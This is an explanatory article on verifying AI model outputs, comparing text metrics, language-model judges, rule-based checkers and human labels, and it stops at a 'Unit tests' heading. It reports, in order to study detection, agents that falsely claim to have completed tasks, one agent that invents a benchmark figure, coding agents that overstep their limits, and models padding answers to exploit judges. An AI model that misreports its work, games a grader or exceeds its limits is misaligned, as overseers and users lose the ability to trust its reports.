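# Combining evaluation metrics, rule-based detectors and selective human annotation to verify model outputs

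## Verifiers and how their errors are counted

Verifying a model output means deciding whether something an AI model has produced, such as an answer, a piece of code or a finished task, is acceptable. Whatever makes this decision is a verifier, whether it is a program, another AI model or a person. Developers use verifiers to score models on benchmarks and to stop bad outputs from reaching users. A single benchmark or product can generate far more outputs than people have time to read, so automatic verifiers judge most of them and people check a small share. Automatic verifiers are sometimes wrong, and much of the subject is about measuring how often they accept bad outputs and how often they reject good ones.

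An agent is a model that works through a task by calling software tools. Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer-service agent to change a booking. The agent makes some calls to the reservation system, then reports that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of either. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this a false success. Of 1,797 airline runs from a public benchmark with simulated customers, 393 failed, and the agent claimed to have done the job in 45% of those failures, or about one in ten of all runs.

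Different verifiers would examine different parts of this output. A text metric compares the agent's message with a reference message and would probably score it highly, because a false confirmation uses the same words as a true one. A database check queries only the reservation table and finds no reservation. A language-model judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent finished the task. A person can read the conversation, check the booking record, and also notice that the customer had asked for the morning flight.

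The judge performs worst here. Advani tried five judge models, all released in 2024 or 2025, with several prompts each. No combination scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one (guessing gives 0.5). The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Newer models may well do better, but the database check doesn't depend on how well the judge performs.

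### Three families of grader

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that the AI company published in January 2026, divides graders into code-based, model-based and human.

Code-based graders include string comparisons, unit tests and checks on the final state of a system, such as the query to the reservation table. Anthropic lists them as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. However, they are brittle, because they fail valid answers that depart from the expected pattern, and they handle nuance poorly. Text metrics are also code-based graders, since a program computes them, but someone has to choose a threshold to turn a metric's number into a verdict.

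Anthropic's examples show how brittle checks can misjudge a model. On a flight-booking task, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the check marked it as a failure. The same model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published computational results. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive software harness around the model, it scored 95%. The two scores don't show how much of the gap came from wrong verdicts alone, but a reader of the first score would have badly misjudged the model.

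Model-based graders are language models that grade against a rubric, compare two outputs, or vote as a panel. Anthropic describes them as flexible, scalable and able to handle open-ended work. But they cost more than code, may return different verdicts on the same output, and need to be calibrated against human graders. Human graders set the standard of quality, but they are slow, expensive and often have to be experts. Anthropic advises using code where possible, models where necessary, and people judiciously to validate the rest.

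Every error rate needs a standard, and in practice automatic verdicts are measured against the human label, which is a person's verdict. Human labels are also imperfect. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks, and two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both reviewed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.4% agreement for phone-operating agents. When an automatic judge and a human label differ, the judge is occasionally right.

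### Two kinds of error

A verifier can accept a bad output or reject a good one. The false accept rate, *a*, is the share of bad outputs that it accepts or fails to flag. The false reject rate, *r*, is the share of good outputs that it rejects or flags. For a detector, which is a verifier that looks for one kind of failure, a more natural measure is the catch rate, the share of bad outputs it flags, or 1 − *a*. None of these rates depends directly on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are bad.

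Suppose a detector examines 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are bad, a base rate of 2%. Its catch rate is 90% and its false reject rate is 5%.

| | Good output (980) | Bad output (20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 931 correct accepts | 2 false accepts |
| **Verifier rejects or flags** | 49 false rejects (false alarms) | 18 correct flags |

The detector raises 67 flags, of which 18 (27%) are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because 5% of the 980 good outputs is 49, while 90% of the 20 bad ones is 18. If half of the 1,000 outputs were bad, the same detector would raise 450 correct flags and 25 false alarms, and 95% of its flags would be correct.

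*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers, using a collection of citations of which 54% were bad. GPT-5.1, working without any database, caught 84% of the bad citations and flagged 41% of the good ones, which implies that about 71% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of citations were bad, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, just 4% of its flags would be correct. At that rate, even the best of the independent tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be right in only about 16% of its flags, and it misses more than half of the bad citations. A venue that acted on such flags without a human check would mostly accuse named authors whose citations were good.

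Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides the problem. The detector in the table is right on 949 of 1,000 outputs, while one that accepted every output would be right on 980.

### Precision, recall and the positive case

Published studies usually report precision and recall instead of *a* and *r*. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of truly positive cases that the verifier finds. "Positive" generally means a flag in work on detectors and a pass in work on judging task success. For the detector above, precision is 27% and recall is 90% if a flag counts as positive. If a pass does, the same table gives a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 95%. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) cite this asymmetry as one of their objections to using precision to choose judges. Each precision or recall figure below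 is therefore labelled with its positive case.

The base rate enters precision whichever way round it goes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which counts a pass as positive, writes the dependence out. If *g* is the share of good outputs, then

precision = *g*(1 − *r*) / [*g*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *g*)*a*].

When a pass counts as positive, recall is 1 − *r*. A rule-based check with high precision and low recall therefore seldom passes a failure but often rejects a success. Lù and colleagues found this pattern in the official rule-based checks of five web-agent benchmarks. Precision was 83.8% and recall was 55.9%, so the rules rejected 44% of the runs that experts judged successful.

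### One number for a verifier

Two error rates make it awkward to rank verifiers, since one may have the lower *a* and another the lower *r*. Youden's J combines them:

J = 1 − *a* − *r*.

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so J = 0. Deciding by coin toss also gives J = 0. The detector in the table has J = 0.85 at any base rate. Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and ranks verifiers in the same order.

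The choice of summary metric can reverse the ranking of two verifiers. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) compared several ways of finding planted errors on a test panel where most items were bad. One judge flagged 87.1% of the bad items and 53.3% of the good ones, while a battery of tests flagged 47.7% of the bad items and none of the good ones. The judge scored higher on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (counting a flag as positive), by 0.82 to 0.65. The battery scored higher on J, the share of bad items flagged minus the share of good items flagged, by 0.48 to 0.34. F1 ignores correct accepts, so a verifier can flag nearly everything on a panel with few good items and still score well. A stronger judge model later scored 0.72 on J, higher than both.

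J gives *a* and *r* equal weight, so it can hide differences in the kinds of errors verifiers make. Converted to counts, the percentages that Wang and colleagues published for 205 phone-agent runs show that a rule-based check accepted 1 of 127 failed runs and rejected 10 of 78 successful ones. A judge built on GPT-5-mini accepted 11 of the failures and rejected 5 of the successes. J is 0.86 for the rule and 0.85 for the judge, but the rule is clearly better for someone who mainly wants to keep failures out.

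Collot and colleagues recommend J for comparing how often different models misbehave, and they make a strong case for that use. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 outputs are bad. Judge A catches 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and Judge B catches 47 with 69. Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. But a team that must read every flag would have to read 64 more false alarms with Judge A to catch 16 more bad outputs, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed failure is.

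### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa comes from the study of human raters, where neither rater counts as the truth. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It is almost always lower than raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured 21 judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by about 10 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest for the weakest judges, such as Qwen 3 8B, which agreed with the labels on 83% of pairs but had a kappa of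 0.62.

When failures are rare, kappa can be near zero even if raters agree on almost every output. If two raters each flag ten outputs in 1,000 and never flag the same one, they agree on 98% of the outputs. Chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement, so kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, found kappas of this size for one judge on two rare kinds of violation, despite high raw agreement. The detector in the table has a kappa of 0.40 against the human labels when 2% of outputs are bad, and 0.85 when half are bad, though the detector itself is unchanged. A kappa from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to kappa on another with a different base rate. It is still a sensible measure of whether two people understand a rubric in the same way.

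### A correct verdict and a correct score

People sometimes need a verifier to give the right verdict on each output, because they will block it, ship it or send it back. At other times they need only an overall rate, such as the share of tasks an agent completes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls these uses content filtering and prevalence estimation. It measures content filtering by how often the judge and humans make the same decision, and prevalence estimation by bias, which is the judge's rate minus the human rate.

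Bias follows directly from the two error rates. With a base rate *b*, the share of outputs that a verifier accepts is, on average,

(1 − *r*)(1 − *b*) + *ab*.

The detector in the table gives a score of 93.3% when 98% of the outputs are good, so the bias is −4.7 points. The bias can also be positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with *a* = 30% and *r* = 10%. This judge gives a score of 60% if half of the outputs are good, and 87% if 95% are good. Its score is too high when fewer than 75% of the outputs are good and too low when more than 75% are. At exactly 75%, the false accepts and false rejects are equal in number, so the score is correct.

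Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from checking one set of outputs rather than another. It shrinks as the number of outputs grows, but bias does not. If people correctly label a random 100 outputs from a system that is right 98% of the time, the score has a standard error of 1.4 points and no bias. Running the detector on 100,000 outputs cuts the standard error below 0.1 points but leaves the score 4.7 points too low. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off between a small, noisy human sample and a large, biased set of judge verdicts. The usual remedy is to measure the bias on the human sample and subtract it.

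A verifier's overall score can be exactly right even when many of its verdicts are wrong. If 200 outputs in 1,000 are bad, and a verifier accepts 40 of the bad ones and rejects 40 of the good ones, it reports the true pass rate of 80% despite making 80 mistakes. Changes in a judge's verdicts between repeated runs can largely cancel in a similar way. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but on average 21.2% of the prompts received a different verdict (win, tie or loss) from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 105 verdicts changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. Such a judge may be consistent enough to compare two models but still be a poor source of labels for individual answers.

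In practice, a judge that does better on one aim usually does better on the other. Across 30 combinations of judging method and model, Wang and colleagues found that judges with more accurate verdicts also ranked agents more as humans did (a rank correlation of 0.89) and estimated the agents' success rates more accurately. Precision, the share of a judge's passes that were correct, did not correlate with ranking quality. A judge can reach high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, but the successes it rejects may belong mostly to one agent, which would then rank too low.

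## Metrics and language-model judges

### Comparing an output with a reference

Many metrics compare an output with a reference, an answer people have already accepted as correct. Suppose a visitor asks when a museum closes on Sunday, and the reference is "The museum closes at five on Sunday". One model correctly replies "Sunday closing time is 5 pm", and another wrongly replies "The museum closes at nine on Sunday".

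Exact match scores an output 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, so both replies score 0. It suits answers that can take only one form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Its precision is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, its recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The correct reply has six words and shares only "Sunday" with the seven-word reference, so its precision is 1/6 and its recall is 1/7, for an F1 of 0.15. The wrong reply shares six of its seven words and scores 0.86. AssistantBench, a benchmark of information-seeking web tasks, uses this metric. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Illusion of Progress?* that it is of limited use for open-ended tasks.

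N-gram metrics also count shared sequences of words. BLEU, a translation metric, calculates the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur in the reference. It takes their geometric mean and penalises outputs shorter than the reference. For the wrong reply, the four shares are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, which gives a score of 0.49. The correct reply has no two-word sequence in common with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0 unless the software smooths the zero shares. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference the output covers. For example, ROUGE-2 recall is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the output.

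| Metric | "Sunday closing time is 5 pm" (correct) | "The museum closes at nine on Sunday" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token-overlap F1 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0 | 0.67 |

Three of the four metrics rank the wrong reply above the correct one, and exact match gives both the same score. The word "nine" makes the whole reply false, but an overlap metric counts it as one mismatch among seven words.

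Embedding metrics don't require identical words. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar uses get similar embeddings. BERTScore pairs the words of the output with the closest words of the reference and computes precision, recall and F1 from the similarities. "5" can match "five", so the correct reply should score higher. But "nine" is also similar to "five", so the wrong reply probably loses few points.

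Learned metrics are models trained to predict human ratings. COMET-22, for example, takes in the source text, the translation and the reference, and outputs a quality score. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's entries of the two main types, one that predicts a single score and one that marks each error in the text. The training data for the first includes MQM ratings, for which annotators mark errors and the penalty is generally one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Such a metric can learn that a wrong closing time matters more than odd word order if its training data contains enough mistakes of that kind.

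### Current translation and summarisation metrics

WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, tests whether metrics match human ratings on which of two translation systems is better (the system level) and which of two translations of the same passage is better (the segment level). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies for 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

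| Metric or judge | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (embedding similarity) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The judges were best at ranking systems but poor at ranking single translations, where GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a control metric that had access to neither the source text nor a reference.

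Lavie and colleagues were surprised that the old overlap metrics did so well, and they did not settle why. They point out that the passages were longer and harder than in earlier years. The cause may partly be that developers had tuned some translation systems to do well on learned metrics. When the organisers repeated the system-level analysis on a selected set of systems, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF hardly changed.

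By 2026 the judges led at both levels. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces that year's WMT results for eight translation directions. A reference-free entry built on Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 on systems and 0.736 on segments, compared with 0.890 and 0.601 for chrF, 0.862 and 0.610 for COMET-22, and 0.858 and 0.496 for BERTScore. WMT had changed its segment-level measure from the share of pairs in the right order to a correlation between score differences, so comparing the two years doesn't show how much the judges improved. In 2026 their lead was large on segments but small on systems, which chrF still ranked fairly well without using a model.

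Both kinds of metric have known weaknesses. On test sets built for the 2025 task, some metrics gave good scores to fluent but irrelevant text, and some followed human ratings poorly in languages with little training data. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the translation contest's organisers averaged several learned metrics and judges, but said that human ratings would supersede the result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a more practical standard and rates metrics by how much human labelling they save.

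Summaries are harder to score against a reference because two good summaries of one article may include different facts. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested models in 30 languages on several tasks, including summarising a text in another language. They report limitations in automatic evaluation there too, and also collected human annotations.

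### From a score to a verdict

A metric becomes a verifier when someone sets a threshold and accepts every output that scores at or above it. Suppose people have labelled 100 outputs as good and 100 as bad, and a metric has scored each one from 0 to 100. Of the good outputs, 5 score below 40, 15 score from 40 to 59, 40 score from 60 to 79, and 40 score 80 or more. The numbers of bad outputs in the same ranges are 40, 35, 20 and 5.

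| Accept if the score is at least | False accept rate *a* | False reject rate *r* | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 5% | 0.35 |
| 60 | 25% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 80 | 5% | 60% | 0.35 |

Raising the threshold lowers *a* or leaves it unchanged, and raises *r* or leaves it unchanged. J is highest at 60, but the number of errors of each kind also depends on the base rate. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are bad, raising the threshold from 40 to 60 prevents 35 false accepts and adds 135 false rejects, or about four for each false accept prevented. Raising it from 60 to 80 prevents another 20 false accepts and adds 360 false rejects, or 18 for each. The right threshold therefore depends on how many good outputs a team would reject to stop one bad one.

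A threshold that works on one kind of output may fail on another. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) builds translations of matched quality in several languages and proposes a way to align metrics' scores across them. The scores follow different distributions in different languages, so without alignment a single threshold could be strict in one language and lenient in another.

### How a judge works

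A judge receives a task, one or more outputs and grading instructions, usually with a rubric that lists what a good output must do. It may return a score, choose the better of two outputs, or give a pass or fail. Some judges write out their reasoning first, while others are trained to return only a number. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. That paper showed that strong judges agreed with human annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and it documented the judges' biases.

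A reference answer gives the judge something to check against. In the museum example, the judge can compare "nine" with "five" instead of relying on its own knowledge of the opening hours. In the 2025 translation task, one team ran OpenAI's o3 as a judge with and without a reference. The reference raised its segment-level accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549 but its system-level accuracy only from 0.833 to 0.846.

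Rubrics break a judgement into smaller questions. Tencent's TransRubric has the judge list each translation error with its type and severity before giving a score out of 100. On the 2026 WMT data, it averaged 0.832 across the two levels, compared with 0.830 for the official entry built on the same Gemini model. The gain in accuracy was negligible, but a list of errors is easier to check and act on than a score alone.

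TransRubric's scores also vary much less than people's. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations, and the standard deviation of their scores for one translation averaged 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. The comparison is uneven because it sets ten different people against ten runs of one judge. On the more useful question of which of two translations is better, TransRubric agreed with the experts' standard on 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, though three of the ten did slightly better than TransRubric.

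### Position, length and other biases

A judge can be wrong because it lacks knowledge, for example if it marks "the square root of 36 is 7" as correct. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate such errors from biases, in which something irrelevant to quality changes the verdict. A biased judge might correctly judge that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, but prefer the opposite answer when that answer cites an impressive-sounding book. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) names three common biases, which are position bias (favouring an answer for where it appears), verbosity bias (favouring an answer for its length) and self-preference (favouring answers from the judge's own model).

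Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench by showing each pair of answers in both orders. Without bias, the first-placed answer would win half the time. Its win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always better, since the difference was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. Repeating a test does not expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but strongly favoured one position.

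An average can be near 50% even when many verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions can largely cancel, as in Yorke's repeated runs. MiniMax M2.7 was only 2 points from 50% on MT-Bench, but in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which used a different set of answer pairs, it changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and accepting only verdicts that agree catches these cases but doubles the number of calls to the judge.

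Two studies of length bias appear to conflict, but they measure different things. Norman and colleagues found almost no bias, with a correlation between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Zhou and colleagues edited pairs of answers so that the worse one became longer. Qwen3-8B then reversed 41.2% of its previously correct verdicts, although its correlation in the other study was only 0.001. Length may have little overall relation to a judge's verdicts on ordinary answers, while deliberate padding still changes many of them. The second result is more relevant to anyone who expects models or their developers to exploit the judge.

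Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of test for 12 biases. They started from pairs with a known human preference and added a misleading cue. When this involved rewriting an answer, they used a second model to discard pairs in which the edit had changed which answer was better. The table shows how often four judges, all from 2025 or earlier, switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one, as a share of their initially correct verdicts.

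| Judge | Longer wrong answer | Attractive formatting | "Most people prefer this one" | Order | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |

Prometheus did worst even though its developers had trained it specifically to judge. But for the strong judges, these figures overstate the bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, which the cue can't explain. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, so most of its changes followed the cues. Different judges may share a bias, which limits how much a vote among them can help.

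### The Universal Verifier

Judging a computer-use agent, which works through websites by clicking and typing, is harder than judging a short answer because one task may produce dozens of screenshots, and only one of them may show that the agent failed. Two earlier judges handle these screenshots differently. The evaluator from the WebVoyager benchmark gives a language model the agent's final answer and up to 30 screenshots. WebJudge, from Xue and colleagues, lists the task's key requirements, scores each screenshot for relevance from 1 to 5, and then judges the agent from its actions and the screenshots that score above a threshold. It leaves out the final answer because agents often make false claims there.

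*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a third judge, the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research developed with Browserbase. It first writes a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, a single model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

Even a separate rubric can contain requirements that aren't in the task. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information and links to both sites, so an agent that had completed the task got 5 points out of 9 and failed. The improved rubric left out these requirements, and the same run passed with 5 out of 6. The rubric can also contain conditional criteria, such as reporting the price of a seat if a direct flight exists.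 If the condition doesn't hold, the criterion is excluded from the total.

The verifier next scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. This preserves evidence for requirements the agent dealt with early in a long run. The verifier scores the rubric first from the agent's written actions and again with the screenshots, and a mismatch may reveal that the agent made something up. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, when the page it had opened gave 2.8%. A further pass looks for side effects that no rubric could list in advance, such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

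It then returns a process score and an outcome verdict. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, and it measures how well the agent worked. The outcome verdict is a pass or fail on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for, and reports this, gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. Developers can compare the two to tell an agent's mistakes from obstacles on the website.

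Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges' outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. They also ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses. J is calculated from the judges' error rates.

| Judge and model | Internal set (140 runs): *a*, *r*, J | Browserbase set (106 runs): *a*, *r*, J |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 24%, 0.31 | 60%, 12%, 0.28 |
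| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 44%, 0.46 | 28%, 18%, 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 33%, 0.45 | 40%, 12%, 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 57%, 0.36 | 26%, 29%, 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 32%, 0.67 | 8%, 31%, 0.61 |

The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer failures than the other two, but it also rejects about a third of the successes. It suits a team that wants to keep failed runs out of a training set, but it would understate an agent's success rate. Changing the model shifts this balance much as changing a threshold does. On the internal set, with the same rubrics, GPT-5.2 accepted none of the failures and rejected 28% of the successes, while GPT-5.1 accepted 12% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes.

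Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design, arguing that a newer model improved the older judges only modestly. Results on the internal set support this explanation. Results on the Browserbase set support it less clearly, because GPT-5.2 nearly doubled J for WebVoyager's judge and brought it within 0.07 of the Universal Verifier's.

The labels raise a larger doubt. The internal set is also the one on which the team refined the Universal Verifier over 32 experiments, so its results there probably overstate its accuracy. Outside annotators labelled each run in the Browserbase set twice, first on their own and then after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. The table uses the second labels. Against the first labels, the verifier's false accept rate was still 5%, but it rejected 62% of the successes, and its kappa was 0.39 instead of 0.63. Two annotators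 working without the verifier had a kappa of 0.57 with each other. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore holds only after they have read its verdicts.

The second labels may still be right. Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure, and one annotator described real oversights, such as a cheaper car still visible in the search results after the agent had picked a more expensive one. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the correction of real mistakes. The low false accept rate is the more reliable finding because it hardly depends on which labels are used.

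### Agreement on a new dataset

Xue and colleagues reported that WebJudge agreed with people on about 85% of runs from their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. Agreement was 64% on the Browserbase runs, which use tasks from the same benchmark, and 72% on Microsoft's internal set. Agreement for WebVoyager's judge fell from 85% in its original test to 67% and 48% on these two sets. The agent, the annotators and the guidelines had all changed, and any of them could lower agreement. Human standards also differ. When an expert on Rosset's team rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had passed, 8 failed.

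Judges that rely on shortcuts are especially likely to perform worse than expected on new data. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers to questions about images, and found that they tend to choose the more informative answer whether or not it fits the image. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the same judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance because the shortcut worked less often.

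The ranking of judges can change from one benchmark to another. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. Its kappa fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The two models were almost level on MT-Bench, so those results would have been little help to a team choosing a judge to check facts.

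The Universal Verifier's error rates can't be the same on every benchmark either. If it always rejected 32% of successes and accepted almost no failures, it could accept at most about 68% of runs, even if every run succeeded. But when Rosset and colleagues applied their verifier to a GPT-5 agent on the WebVoyager benchmark, it accepted 71%. The benchmark's own judge, which is usually lenient, put the success rate at 90.6%. If the true rate was no higher than that, the Universal Verifier must have rejected at most about 22% of the successes.

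## Rule-based checks and detectors

A rule-based check is a fixed program, so if it mishandles one kind of answer, it will do so every time that kind of answer appears.

Some rules test whether an output succeeds at its task. These are answer checkers, unit tests, and checks on the final state of a database or set of files. Other rules detect a pattern or behaviour that may have little to do with success. They validate a format, search text for keywords, or scan an agent's trace, the record of its messages, tool calls and results. The table gives a small invented rule of each kind and an output it misjudges.

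| Kind of rule | Small example | Output it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Accept if the text after "Final answer:" is "0.5" | "Final answer: 1/2" is correct but fails |
| Unit test | Accept a median function if it returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 | A function that averages the smallest and largest numbers passes |
| State check | Accept if the bookings table has a seat for the customer on flight 210 | An agent that booked the seat but also cancelled the customer's return flight passes |
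| Format check | Accept a calendar command if it is valid JSON (a text format for data) with the fields "action" and "date" | The user wanted to add an event, and a command that deletes one passes |
| Keyword detector | Flag a refusal if the reply contains "I can't" | "I can't recommend this museum highly enough" gets a flag |
| Trace detector | Record a check if the agent repeats an earlier calculation | An agent stuck in a loop gets credit for checking its work |

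A developer could fix any of these rules by adding a condition or two. But it is hard to know in advance which conditions are missing, and a condition that prevents one error may cause another.

### Answer checkers

An answer checker first extracts the final answer, for example by taking whatever follows "Final answer:". It then normalises this text by removing spaces, currency signs and other details that don't affect the meaning. Finally, it compares the result with the reference, either character by character, as a number within some tolerance, or with algebra software that treats *x* + *x* and 2*x* as equal. A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. If the model writes "so we get one half", the program may find nothing to extract. If the model writes "0.5." and the program keeps the full stop, the text won't exactly match a reference of "0.5". And "1/2" matches "0.5" only if the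 program converts fractions.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured without human labels how often verifiers reject correct answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a newline or turning a fraction into a decimal. The rewritten answers are still correct, so every rejection is an error.

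| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade that compares strings, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced expressions (52%) |
| math-verify, an open-source library, set to read the typesetting language LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
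| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The two settings of math-verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged. A full stop or newline at the end of an answer caused far more such errors than the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, which earlier work had blamed. A few lines of code would fix the errors from trailing characters.

The range from 53.8% to 95.2% doesn't translate directly into lost benchmark points. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages cover somewhat different sets of answers. Real models also don't produce these rewritings in the proportions tested. Still, a benchmark score clearly depends on the checker and its settings, which few papers report.

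Studies of real outputs also find that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, by Huang and colleagues, rules for mathematics had a precision of at least 0.99 (counting a pass as positive) but an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general-science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. Another study examined 226,000 answers that rules had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The false reject rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected, would be lower than 38.5% if the rules had also accepted many correct answers.

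Rule-based checks can accept wrong answers. The cascade in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01% of the reference. This tolerance is sensible for measurements but not for counts. For example, it allows an answer of 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. The cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Its false accept rate on these answers averaged 16% across the two groups, a figure that would change with the share of large numbers in the test set.

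### Unit tests

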